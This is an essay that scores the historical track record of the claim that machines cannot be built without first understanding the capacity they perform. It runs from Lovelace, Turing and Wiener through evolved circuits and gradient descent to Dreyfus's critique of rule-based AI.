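# The track record of arguments that we cannot build what we do not understand

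## What the argument claims and how to score it

The understanding-first argument is that nobody can build a machine with a given mental capacity until somebody understands how that capacity works. Critics of artificial intelligence have applied it to chess, language, vision and intelligence as a whole. The computer scientist and author Jaron Lanier gave a very short version, quoted in Maureen Dowd's New York Times column *Silicon Valley Sharknado* (2014): "We don't yet understand how brains work, so we can't build one." A day later, in the Business Insider article *Why We Can't Yet Build True Artificial Intelligence, Explained In One Sentence*, Dylan Love presented Lanier's words as a complete explanation of why truly intelligent machines were not coming soon.

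Critics have used the argument to claim that certain things were impossible or far off. Engineers have since built some of them, so the argument now has a track record. Scoring it takes some care, because people who make the argument mean different things by "understand" and draw conclusions of very different strength.

### The premises

Take any capacity X, such as recognising faces or translating Russian. Spelled out, the argument runs:

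1. To build a machine that does X, someone must specify a procedure for doing X.
2. To specify a procedure for X, someone must know how X is done.
3. Nobody knows how X is done.
4. So nobody can yet build a machine that does X.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 3 is often true, at least where X is something brains do. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) wrote that we don't know how most kinds of thoughts are represented in the brain, adding "That doesn't mean we never will". Few of Lanier's opponents would have disputed that. The disagreement is about premises 1 and 2.

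Premise 2 is ambiguous, because "how X is done" might mean how people do it (the strict reading) or any way of doing it (the loose reading). On the strict reading, a pocket calculator refutes the premise, since its designers did not need to know how a clerk's brain adds. On the loose reading, the premise is close to a truism, but premise 3 becomes much harder to establish, because the critic has to show that nobody knows any workable procedure, and ignorance about brains doesn't show that. An argument that uses the loose reading for premise 2 and the strict one for premise 3 proves nothing. Lanier's sentence mentions only brains, so it needs the strict reading throughout. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus supported premise 3 better, by pointing to skills that people have but cannot put into rules.

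The founders of artificial intelligence started from a similar view. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The founders claimed that such a description would be enough, not that it was necessary. But they planned to build machines from descriptions, and they disagreed with their critics mostly about whether those descriptions would be found.

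### Explicit programming and learned systems

For a long time, Premise 1 simply described how programmers worked. In explicit programming, a person writes out the steps or rules by which a machine does a task. Christopher Strachey, an early British computer scientist, explained the process in Scientific American's *System Analysis and Programming*. The programmer first analyses the task to decide exactly what the machine must do, then writes the required operations in a form the computer can use, so a programmer who can't finish the analysis can't write the program.

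The builder of a learned system chooses a general-purpose structure with many adjustable numbers and a way of scoring its output, then runs an automatic procedure that changes the numbers to improve the score on examples or trials. Alan Turing proposed building machines by teaching them as early as 1950. The Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), an explanation for lay readers of the physics prize won by John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, likens ordinary software to a recipe. It contrasts this with learning by example, which can handle problems too vague and complicated for step-by-step instructions.

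The structure is now usually a neural network, which is a large set of simple units, or nodes, with connections between them. Each node holds a value, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. If the task is to name the animal in a photograph, the input is a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Each node combines the values that reach it, counting those on stronger connections more, and passes on the result. The builder reads the values of a few final nodes as "cat", "dog" or "squirrel".

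The weights start out more or less random, and so do the answers. Training consists of putting in an example, comparing the output with the right answer, and shifting each weight a little in the direction that would have brought the output closer. This is repeated with further examples, and may go on for millions of rounds. No one ever writes down what a cat looks like. The Nobel text compares this to the way small children learn to point out cats from a few encounters, without diagrams or any explanation of what a species or a mammal is.

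The builder ends up with a very long list of numbers and, if training went well, a program that works. "Inside the model, it's just a bunch of numbers", Joshua Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*. Hopfield's 1982 network had 30 nodes and 435 connections, so there were fewer than 500 numbers to track. The networks behind today's language models can have more than a trillion.

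Someone still has to specify how a learned system's attempts will be judged. In *Verifiability*, published in November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that hand-written software easily automates what people can specify, while learned software easily automates what they can verify. For a network to practise a task, he wrote, it must be able to start afresh and make many attempts, and an automatic process must reward each one. None of this requires an explanation of how to do the task. Most people can tell at a glance whether a photograph shows a cat, so they can mark a machine's answers even though they could not say how they tell.

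So premise 1 is false as a general rule about building machines, but that does not settle any particular case. Builders find out by trying whether training will produce a given capacity. Karpathy himself expected progress to lag on tasks that require creativity, strategy or common sense, because nobody can score them automatically.

### What there is to understand

A complaint that "we don't understand it" can be about the capacity, the system or the method.

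Understanding of the capacity means knowing how people or animals do the task, or what doing it consists of. For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowded station, but hardly anyone can say how. Lanier's remark is about this kind of understanding.

Understanding of the system means knowing how a particular built machine arrives at its outputs. Many offices have a spreadsheet, left behind by a former colleague, whose totals are right every month even though nobody there can trace where they come from. Large learned systems present the same problem on a far greater scale. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies the company's models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Even with the new tools it presents for looking inside a model, it took a few hours of human effort to follow what the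 model did with a prompt of a few dozen words.

Understanding the method means knowing why a way of building works and what it will produce. A cook who knows why baking powder makes a cake rise can guess what doubling it will do, while a cook who only follows the recipe has to bake the cake to find out. AI developers are often like the second cook. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, how and why general-purpose models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

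Someone can have one of these without the others. For example, they could train a network to recognise faces, learn nothing about how people recognise faces, and be unable to explain what the network is doing. Each is also a matter of degree. Neural networks began in the 1940s as an attempt to describe brain cells mathematically, and one of the basic rules for training them comes from Donald Hebb's psychological hypothesis that connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons work together. A builder who uses these ideas understands something about the capacity, but far less than the critics thought necessary.

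### What people conclude from it

People draw three different conclusions from these complaints. Suppose an office receives a contract in a language nobody there can read. One employee says the office will never have a translation without someone who can read the language. This is an impossibility claim, that the thing cannot be built at all without understanding. A second says a translation will come, but not this year, because somebody has to learn the language first. This is a delay claim, that the thing will come late because understanding will come late. A third says a computer program could produce a fluent English version before lunch, but nobody would then have good grounds for signing the contract. This is a safety claim, that people may build the thing without understanding it but will not have grounds to trust it.

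Lanier's sentence is a delay claim because it includes the word "yet" and he also remarked that we may understand thought one day. Love read it that way too. Delay claims need an extra premise about how slowly understanding will come, and the people who make them seldom defend that premise.

Impossibility and delay claims usually rest on a lack of understanding of the capacity, while safety claims rest on a lack of understanding of the system or the method. The difference matters for the record because a working machine that nobody can explain counts against an impossibility claim, but is the kind of machine a safety claim is about. The failure of impossibility claims therefore does not show that unexplained machines are safe to rely on.

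### Two claims that sound similar

When the physicist Richard Feynman died in 1988, the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand" was on his blackboard at Caltech. People who build new organisms often quote it, as the biologist Christina Agapakis reported in Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology*. It is the converse of the understanding-first argument, though the two sound alike. Feynman's sentence means that anyone who understands a thing can create it, whereas the understanding-first argument is that nobody can create a thing without understanding it. Either could be true without the other. A trained network that nobody can explain is a counterexample to the understanding-first argument but is consistent with Feynman's sentence. Feynman may not have had machines in mind. Another line on the same blackboard, which Colosimo (2012) used as the title *Know how to solve every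 problem that has been solved*, suggests that by "create" he meant working a result out for oneself.

The other claim close to this argument is that machines cannot think, whatever they do. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer could converse in perfect Chinese and still understand none of it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) points out that Searle was clear that this puts no limit on what a machine can do. His argument is therefore not a forecast about what we can build. Love's article conflates the claim about thinking with the argument about building. It puts Lanier's sentence next to a complaint by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had no idea what its text meant. But Hofstadter was talking about a machine that somebody had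 already built, and his complaint was about the machine's lack of understanding, not its builders'.

### The scoring rule

To score a claim, we need to know which capacity the critic meant and what understanding the critic thought it required. The claim is refuted if someone built the capacity without that understanding. It is upheld if attempts to build the capacity failed, or succeeded only after people had gained that understanding. It is unscored if there was no agreed test for whether anyone had built the capacity.

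A delay claim can be wrong even if its date is right. Suppose a critic in 1970 says that no machine will do X for thirty years, because a theory of X is thirty years off. If the machine arrives in 2000 and the theory still hasn't, the forecast was accurate but the argument behind it was wrong. Once somebody builds a capacity without understanding it, the claim that understanding had to come first is permanently refuted, whereas a claim supported by thirty years of failure can still be refuted later. Safety claims need a different test, which is whether people had good grounds for relying on a machine that nobody could explain.

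Even a simple rule is hard to apply. Armstrong and colleagues advise judging a prediction only by its original wording and ignoring what its author said later, because people misremember their own forecasts in their favour. They also recommend looking for the most reasonable version that evidence could prove false, which is sometimes very weak. One of their examples is a mathematical argument by Bruce Edmonds that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This still allows a program to beat every human in every situation a human will ever meet, even though it seems to rule out artificial intelligence.

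The score a prediction gets can depend heavily on who marks it. Nine volunteers judged Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, which had been split into 172 statements. Of their 531 judgements, 42% were true or weakly true, and in 11% the volunteer could not classify the statement. A review that Kurzweil had commissioned found him right on 102 of 108 predictions. Those were fairly concrete forecasts about technology. The claim in the LessWrong wiki's summary of Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* is harder to score. It says that to make "actual progress" one must "truly understand" what one is trying to make. Whatever anyone builds, a defender can reply that the progress wasn't actual, or that the builders must have truly understood after all.

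People also change their criteria for intelligence. Larry Tesler's *CV* gives the original wording of a quip the computer scientist made around 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." People treated chess as a test of thinking until a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and then it mattered much less. Deni Ellis Béchard's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, in Scientific American, notes that the news drew little attention when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 by persuading human judges in conversation that it was a person. People may change their criteria in good faith, after discovering that chess took less thinking than they had supposed. But a critic's claim about chess keeps its score even if the critic later names a different test.

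The worst case is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly a machine as capable as a person in every area. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify what counts as "most" or who decides. The Irish Times' *Not even generative AI's developers fully understand how their models work* (2025) observed that developers do not agree on exactly what the term means. Under a contract that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any announcement that OpenAI has reached AGI.

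Lanier's sentence goes unscored for the same reason. Read literally, it is about building a brain, which a language model is not. Love read it as a claim about "true" artificial intelligence, but neither of them proposed a test for that. Lanier has also never objected much to the machines themselves. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he criticized the culture and economics around AI and called the underlying tool useful. His 2014 essay contains a case against premise 1. For three decades, he wrote, researchers looked for a compact algorithm that would translate between languages, and failed. Then in the 1990s a group at IBM and others matched new documents, phrase by phrase, against a huge stock of existing human translations, and got usable results. Lanier's objection to this method was that nobody paid the translators.

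## Must a maker know how the thing works?

Ada Lovelace wrote the best-known early version of the first two premises in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She warned readers against exaggerating its powers. The machine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

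In the same note, Lovelace showed what ordering involved by working out how the engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many parts of mathematics. She started from a formula that gives each number in terms of the earlier ones, broke it into single arithmetical operations, and assigned each result to a column of the machine. Twenty-five operation cards are enough for the whole sequence, because the engine can reuse some of them for each new number. Nobody could have written those cards without a formula, so premises 1 and 2 both hold for this kind of program.

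Her sentence is about one machine, and taken alone it means that knowing how to order a task is enough for the engine to do it. Later writers turned it into a rule that machines can do *only* what we know how to order. Her sentence also leaves open what the order has to be about. Someone might know how to order a machine to play checkers, or only how to order it to learn.

### Turing's answers

Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), gave several answers to Lovelace, some stronger than others. One was that machines often surprised him. He attributed the view that they cannot surprise us to the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He was right that this assumption is false, but that doesn't challenge premise 2, because a programmer can know every step of a program for long division and still be surprised by the quotient.

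Turing's better answer was a machine that could learn. He estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day for fifty years, might produce a program that could pass for an adult in conversation, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed programming a simple "child" machine and educating it. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments less likely. The experimenter would try one child machine after another and see which learned better. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

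Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He knew that a learning machine might sound paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to settle everything it does. He replied that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, while the rules for changing them stay fixed, and he suggested the United States Constitution as a parallel. Lovelace's sentence is still true of a learning machine in the sense that somebody knew how to order it to learn, though nobody had to know how to order it to do what it learned.

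Turing allowed for such machines earlier in the paper, when he was deciding what to admit to the imitation game, his test in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by typed answers. He wanted to admit a machine "which works, but whose manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors", because they had found it largely by experiment. A learning program can fit that description even though he then limited the game to digital computers, which he did for an unrelated reason, to exclude a human being grown from a single cell.

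In 1950 there was little evidence for any of this. Turing had taught one child machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He had shown that premise 1 does not follow from what a computer is. Nobody yet knew whether a machine taught this way could do anything impressive.

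### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years later, the mathematician Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". His article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used a working example, an IBM program that played checkers (draughts).

Wiener explained that a simple game-playing program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and mobility, each with a fixed weight. Its play is rigid, and an opponent can learn to exploit it. A learning program stops from time to time to review past games and work out which weights would have gone best with winning, then plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours, the checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it. It was still clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy at every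 stage.

That programmer was Arthur Samuel, and he rejected Wiener's conclusion. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of the reply he published in *Science* that September. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

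The two men were describing the same kind of program, and they disagreed less than it seems. Samuel had put in the factors and the rule for adjusting their weights, but not the weights the program used to beat him. If "put in" covers everything that follows from what a programmer writes, Samuel's statement is true, but it sets no limit on what can come out. It seems to set one only if we commit the fallacy Turing described and assume that the programmer must have seen the consequences. Samuel was mainly concerned with will and responsibility, and he had a point about those. But his own program had already shown that a machine can be better at a task than its maker.

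Wiener did not find this reassuring. He wrote that programming of this kind removes from the designer's mind "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions. He granted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, but thought they might do so long after they needed to. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. So in the same article, Wiener rejected the claim that we cannot build what we do not understand and warned that building such things could be unsafe.

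Wiener had earlier been less open-minded about machines. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) discussed a 1952 paper in which Wiener expected computers to remain severely limited, partly because of their "spatial inferiority" to the brain. Samuel thought Wiener had mistaken the difficult for the impossible. Information storage and processing, which Wiener had thought beyond the computer, became its main use. Samuel also thought Wiener's later fears were largely unjustified, though he was judging by the much weaker machines of 1981.

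The premise persisted after the exchange. Years after Samuel's checkers program had beaten him, Burck (1964) wrote in the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man* that a researcher could get nothing original out of a machine without having "painstakingly instructed it how to be original".

### The same premise against Darwin

Robert MacKenzie had used premise 2 against the theory of evolution in 1868. He complained that Darwin's whole meaning amounted to the claim that to make a machine of great perfection and beauty "it is not requisite to know how to make it". MacKenzie printed the claim in capitals, thought that stating it was enough to refute it, and wrote that Darwin had put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of Absolute Wisdom.

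The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks this is a good summary of Darwin and sees nothing absurd in it. *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), which takes its title from MacKenzie, gives the example of the caddis fly larva, whose food sieve works much like a lobster trap. There are good reasons for the sieve's features, but neither the larva nor anyone else ever had them in mind. People who make lobster traps mostly do know why the traps are designed as they are, although Dennett allows that some features may also have come from centuries of blind trial and error.

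Dennett credits Turing with a second inversion, alongside Darwin's: a perfect computing machine does not have to know what arithmetic is. Before electronic computers, people did scientific calculations by hand, and many of them had mathematics degrees. Turing showed that a machine could do their job by following rules about symbols. Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension", though he thinks that the more competent a machine becomes, the less convincing it is to deny that it comprehends anything.

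MacKenzie's inversion was a complaint about an ignorant maker. In Dennett's example from Turing, the machine is ignorant, but the people who build adding machines know what addition is. Turing's learning machine is a closer match for Darwin's theory, because its teacher doesn't know how it works.

One can also accept everything Darwin said and still hold that *human* makers have to understand what they make. Dennett himself contrasted the architect Antoni Gaudí, who planned his Barcelona basilica in advance, with termites, which build a similar-looking structure without a plan. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025) objects that Dennett denies nature a designer with foresight but keeps one for human artefacts. The objection has some force, because people can deliberately set up a blind process of trial and selection.

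### How search replaces design

Building by search requires candidates, a score for judging them, and a rule for making new candidates from old ones. The builder then repeats the process many times. In natural selection, the candidates are organisms, the score is how many offspring they leave, and the changes come from mutation and the mixing of genes. In a neural network, each candidate is a setting of the weights, and the usual rule, called gradient descent, shifts each weight a little in the direction that improves the score.

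A single weight is enough to show how it works. Say the builder wants a machine that gives 6 when the input is 2, and decides that the machine will multiply its input x by some number w, so that y = wx. For the input 2 the output is 2w, which misses the target by 6 − 2w. The builder squares the miss to get a measure of badness, called the loss:

loss = (6 − 2w)²

The loss is zero when the output is right and positive otherwise. Its slope, which is the rate at which it changes as w increases, is −4(6 − 2w), or 8w − 24. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small number, the step size, and subtracts the result from w. With a step size of 0.1:

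new w = w − 0.1 × (8w − 24)

If w starts at 0, the slope is −24, so w goes up by 2.4. At 2.4 the slope is only −4.8, so w goes up by 0.48.

| Step | w | Output for input 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 5.76 | 0.0576 |
| 3 | 2.976 | 5.952 | 0.0023 |

Each step removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 3. The builder never entered the number 3 and never divided 6 by 2.

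But the builder did supply the example, the form y = wx, the loss, the rule for changing w, the step size and the starting point, and several of these can go wrong. With a step size of 0.25, w alternates between 0 and 6 forever. With a larger one, it gets further from 3 at every step. The form matters even more. Suppose the builder adds a second example, in which the input 3 should give 10. No value of w fits both examples. With a smaller step size (0.1 is now too large), w settles at about 3.23 and gets both slightly wrong. The formula y = 4x − 2 would fit both perfectly, but it doesn't have the form y = wx, so the search can't find it.

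So a builder has to know something about the method and how to recognize a right answer, but not how to work one out. With one weight, it would be simpler just to divide, but the same procedure works on a billion weights, where nobody could find good values by inspection. Success is less assured at that scale, because the procedure may get stuck at poor values, whereas the loss in the example has a single lowest point.

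### A circuit nobody designed

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran a search of this kind on a physical chip and reported it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). The chip was made of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which needed 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

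The task would be trivial with a clock or some other part to time the input against, but Thompson provided none. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, and the tones' periods are about a hundred thousand times longer. Many people thought it could not be done without such a part.

Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A desktop computer loaded each string into the chip, fed in five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 strings in that generation came from parents chosen by rank, with some mixing and an average of 2.7 random changes each.

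The best of the original 50 circuits gave a constant five volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the behaviour looked perfect in a photograph of the oscilloscope screen, and the last occasional spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. Thompson worked on another project meanwhile, so by his account the experiment "consumed no human time".

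Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. He fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and left each one fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse when he fixed them, in one case severely. Thompson suspected an influence through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Later tests traced the effect to slight changes in the timing of signals passing nearby, but did not explain how the output could depend on the length of each input pulse when nothing in the circuit seemed to be active during the pulse.

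Thompson had to understand some things well. He chose his mutation rate using a theory of how such populations evolve, together with a little experimentation. He also had to design the score carefully. In earlier experiments he had recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold that separates a digital 1 from a 0, and those experiments failed. The search can build on small improvements only if the score registers them. He also had to calibrate the new score so that circuits that simply passed the input through scored zero, because otherwise the search got stuck on them.

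Nobody knew how to tell two tones apart with these parts, and nobody specified how. For this small task, premise 2 is therefore false even on the loose reading, which requires only that someone know some workable procedure. Telling two tones apart is hardly a mental capacity, though, and engineers already knew other ways to do it.

The circuit was fragile, however. It worked over the ten-degree range of temperatures that had occurred during the run, but it made errors when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb beside the chip and when he opened the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening. On a different part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the final population did almost perfectly there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson could find these limits only by testing, because he had no explanation of the circuit that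 he could use to predict them.

### Evolution as an existence proof

An existence proof is a known case showing that something can be done, whether or not we know how. Several writers have treated the human brain as an existence proof for artificial intelligence. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible for heavier-than-air bodies before people managed it. The paper also sets out an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that, because evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, we can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

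The first step alone is enough to refute the strongest impossibility claim, that intelligence cannot arise unless somebody understands it, because intelligence arose once before anyone existed who could understand anything. The "before long" part of the argument needs more support, and Shulman and Bostrom examine two ways of providing it.

One argument is that if blind evolution solved a problem, the problem cannot be very hard, so clever engineers will solve it soon. This depends on how good engineers are at such problems, and evolution provides no evidence about that. Anyone confident enough in engineers could reach the same conclusion without mentioning evolution.

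Another argument is that engineers could rerun something like evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power that would take. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive, and at a generous 100,000 neurons each, they have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Adding other animals brings the total to perhaps 10²⁵. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To fit a billion years into one year, the simulation would have to run a billion times faster than life, so it would need 10³⁷ operations per second. Allowing for cruder and finer models of a neuron, they put the range at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶, and on their figures a century of continued progress in hardware would not close the gap.

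They also thought an engineer could skip much of this work, because evolution was not directed at intelligence and a great deal of it went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites. But they could not say whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, a range over which rerunning evolution goes from hopeless to feasible. Nobody has rerun it, and today's learned systems came from gradient descent, much of it on text and pictures that people had already made.

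Their other objection concerns what we can infer from our own existence. Simple nervous systems may evolve smoothly into human intelligence on most planets with life, or intelligence may take such extraordinary luck that it arises on only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who is around to ask the question lives on a planet where it happened. Because of this observation selection effect, we would see the same evidence in both cases, so we can't determine which is true from that evidence alone.

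How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, finding that you exist is evidence for theories on which there are more observers. That favours the smooth path almost regardless of the biology, which some people find suspicious. On the main alternatives, the answer depends on the biological record. In slides on the same problem, Shulman points to octopuses, crows and elephants, whose intelligence seems to have evolved relatively easily from a flatworm-like common ancestor. So the improbable step, if there was one, probably came either in the evolution of that ancestor's nervous system or between animals like these and us. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record rules out many specific ways intelligence might be very hard to evolve. It should therefore raise our confidence in human-level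 AI, but it is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve.

These objections do not show that building intelligence without understanding it is impossible, because one success, however unlikely, would refute that claim. They might support the weaker claim that it would take longer. If blind search almost never produces intelligence, builders who rely on it could wait a very long time, and understanding might be the quicker way.

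### Whether the optimiser is the maker

Some readers have defended Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 position, that real progress in AI requires true understanding, by arguing that the optimiser, the automatic procedure that adjusts the weights, builds a trained network, rather than people. The optimiser understands nothing, and it needs enormous amounts of data and computing power. The defenders argue that this need is what we should expect if building without understanding is hard.

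Attributing the work to the optimiser does not save premise 2. If the optimiser is the maker, the maker understands nothing, which MacKenzie thought absurd. If the makers are the people who set it running, they don't know the procedure the finished network follows. Either way, nobody had to know how the machine does its task before it could do it.

The claim that building without understanding is inefficient is more reasonable, and it is often true. Anyone who can divide gets w = 3 in one step, while gradient descent is still at 2.976 after three. Thompson's search tested about 250,000 configurations to do something that a clock would have made easy. But this is a weaker claim than "you cannot build it until you understand it", and it leads to different forecasts. If the original claim is right, we should watch the progress of theory to see when a capacity will arrive. If a lack of understanding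 only makes building less efficient, the price of computing matters just as much, and a capacity may arrive without any progress in theory.

Search can also take less human effort than explicit design. Thompson's experiment ran a great many trials but took almost none of his time. Turing estimated that explicit programming would take sixty people fifty years, and he proposed the learning machine because he thought it would take less work.

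## Skills that cannot be written down as rules

In his estimate, Turing assumed that his sixty programmers would know what to write. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a reason to doubt this when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Skill that people have but cannot put into words or rules is called tacit knowledge. Most cyclists can't say how they keep their balance, and Polanyi pointed out that learning the theory of the motor car cannot replace a driver's skill.

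People who drive, translate or recognise a friend cannot state the rules they follow. One argument against artificial intelligence is that a programmer needs rules to write a program, so nobody can program a machine to do these things.

In the weaker version of the argument, people have rules in their heads that they can't access. Patient interviewing might one day bring those rules out, so this version supports only a delay claim. In the stronger version, which Dreyfus held, skilled people don't follow rules at all, so there are no rules to bring out.

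### Dreyfus's paper for RAND

Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California where Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had done pioneering work on AI. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus replied that research on games, problem solving and translation had succeeded quickly on easy cases and then made very little progress. Pattern recognition had been difficult from the start. He thought all four areas had run into trouble because programs lacked at least three of the ways people handle information.

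Dreyfus called one of them fringe consciousness, meaning that things at the edge of our attention affect how we see what is at the centre. The front of a house looks thicker than a façade to someone who knows the house, because they are dimly aware of the rooms behind it. Dreyfus found the same thing in chess. Newell and Simon had recorded a player thinking aloud. The player began by noticing that an enemy rook was undefended, then worked through the possible moves. By Newell and Simon's own estimate, people consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move, which is too few for the player to have found the rook by checking everything.

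Newell and Simon supposed that people carry out many such steps unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, if this unconscious checking is fast and accurate, the player stops at the rook and works out the rest slowly and consciously. He also asked what the player gains by repeating the process consciously if the unconscious checking is slow or inaccurate.

Another human ability was telling the essential from the accidental. A program by Newell and Simon planned solutions to logic puzzles by first ignoring unimportant differences. But the programmers had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential ones and four inessential ones before the programming began. Dreyfus pointed out that this sorting was the part that took insight.

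He called the remaining ability ambiguity tolerance. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, where it might mean within a mile. The listener uses the situation to make the phrase precise enough, without ever having to make it completely precise.

### Three arguments about information

Dreyfus conceded that none of this stopped a computer from getting the same results in its own way, so he also argued that a digital computer could not take in the information it would need. It accepts only separate, unambiguous items, and he thought everyday life could not be broken up into those.

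One argument was that an unlimited number of facts can bear on a decision. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, its jockey and its past races, but the horse may also be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A machine could never finish examining every such possibility, and if it left some out, it would sometimes lose to an intelligent person.

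Dreyfus also argued that programs face a regress. To solve a loosely defined problem, a program must first pick out what is relevant. A second program might do this, but it would need its own way of telling what matters, and so would a third. The regress ends only when a programmer decides what is relevant.

His last argument was that context is circular. The meaning of each word in a sentence depends on the others, so a machine that must settle every meaning exactly can't settle any of them first. He found the same circle in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on things like the threat of a forced mate, and defining those eventually requires saying which pieces are in danger.

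Seymour Papert, a mathematician working on AI at MIT, where Dreyfus taught, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He observed that people at the races overlook allergies too. Anyone without superhuman knowledge will sometimes do worse than another intelligent person. Dreyfus had shown that no machine can consider everything, but that doesn't make machines less intelligent than people.

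The regress and the circle are more serious problems for explicit programming. Learned systems avoid the regress because the network learns what is relevant during training, so nobody has to program it in.

This circularity is not a problem if a machine can start with a rough guess and improve it. Suppose x is 3 more than half of y, and y is 3 more than half of x. Each depends on the other, but we can start by guessing that y is 0. Then x is 3, which makes y 4.5, which makes x 5.25, and both numbers get closer to 6 as we continue. Many translation networks process a sentence similarly, starting with a rough set of numbers for each word and then revising all the sets together several times, each based on the others.

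### A different kind of computer

Dreyfus concluded that significant progress on the harder tasks had to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". The only prototype, he wrote, was "the little-understood human brain".

He admitted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, since it can simulate any physical system. But nobody knew the equations that describe the brain's activity, and solving them would take far too long. He therefore saw two ways to make a digital computer do these tasks, using rules for the task or equations for the brain, and both required an understanding that nobody had. He also considered letting the machine learn, but rejected that for language because, he argued, learning a language already requires the human abilities he had described. Later events refuted this step of his argument most clearly.

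To show which tasks were open to digital computers, Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas.

| Area | What the activities are like | Examples | Suitable programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Meaning and context don't matter; people learn by repetition | Memory games, mazes by trial and error, word-by-word translation, rigid patterns | Decision trees, searching lists |
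| II. Non-formal | Meaning and context matter but are not explicit; people learn from clear examples | Riddles, ill-structured problems, translating natural language, varied and distorted patterns | None |
| III. Simple formal | Meanings are explicit; people mostly learn by rule | Nim, checkers, proofs in decidable mathematics, reading a typed page | Exact procedures, or search that stays small enough |
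| IV. Complex formal | Explicit in principle, but too large to work through; people learn by rule and practice | Chess, go, complex combinatory problems, proofs in undecidable mathematics, complex patterns in noise | Search guided by rules of thumb |

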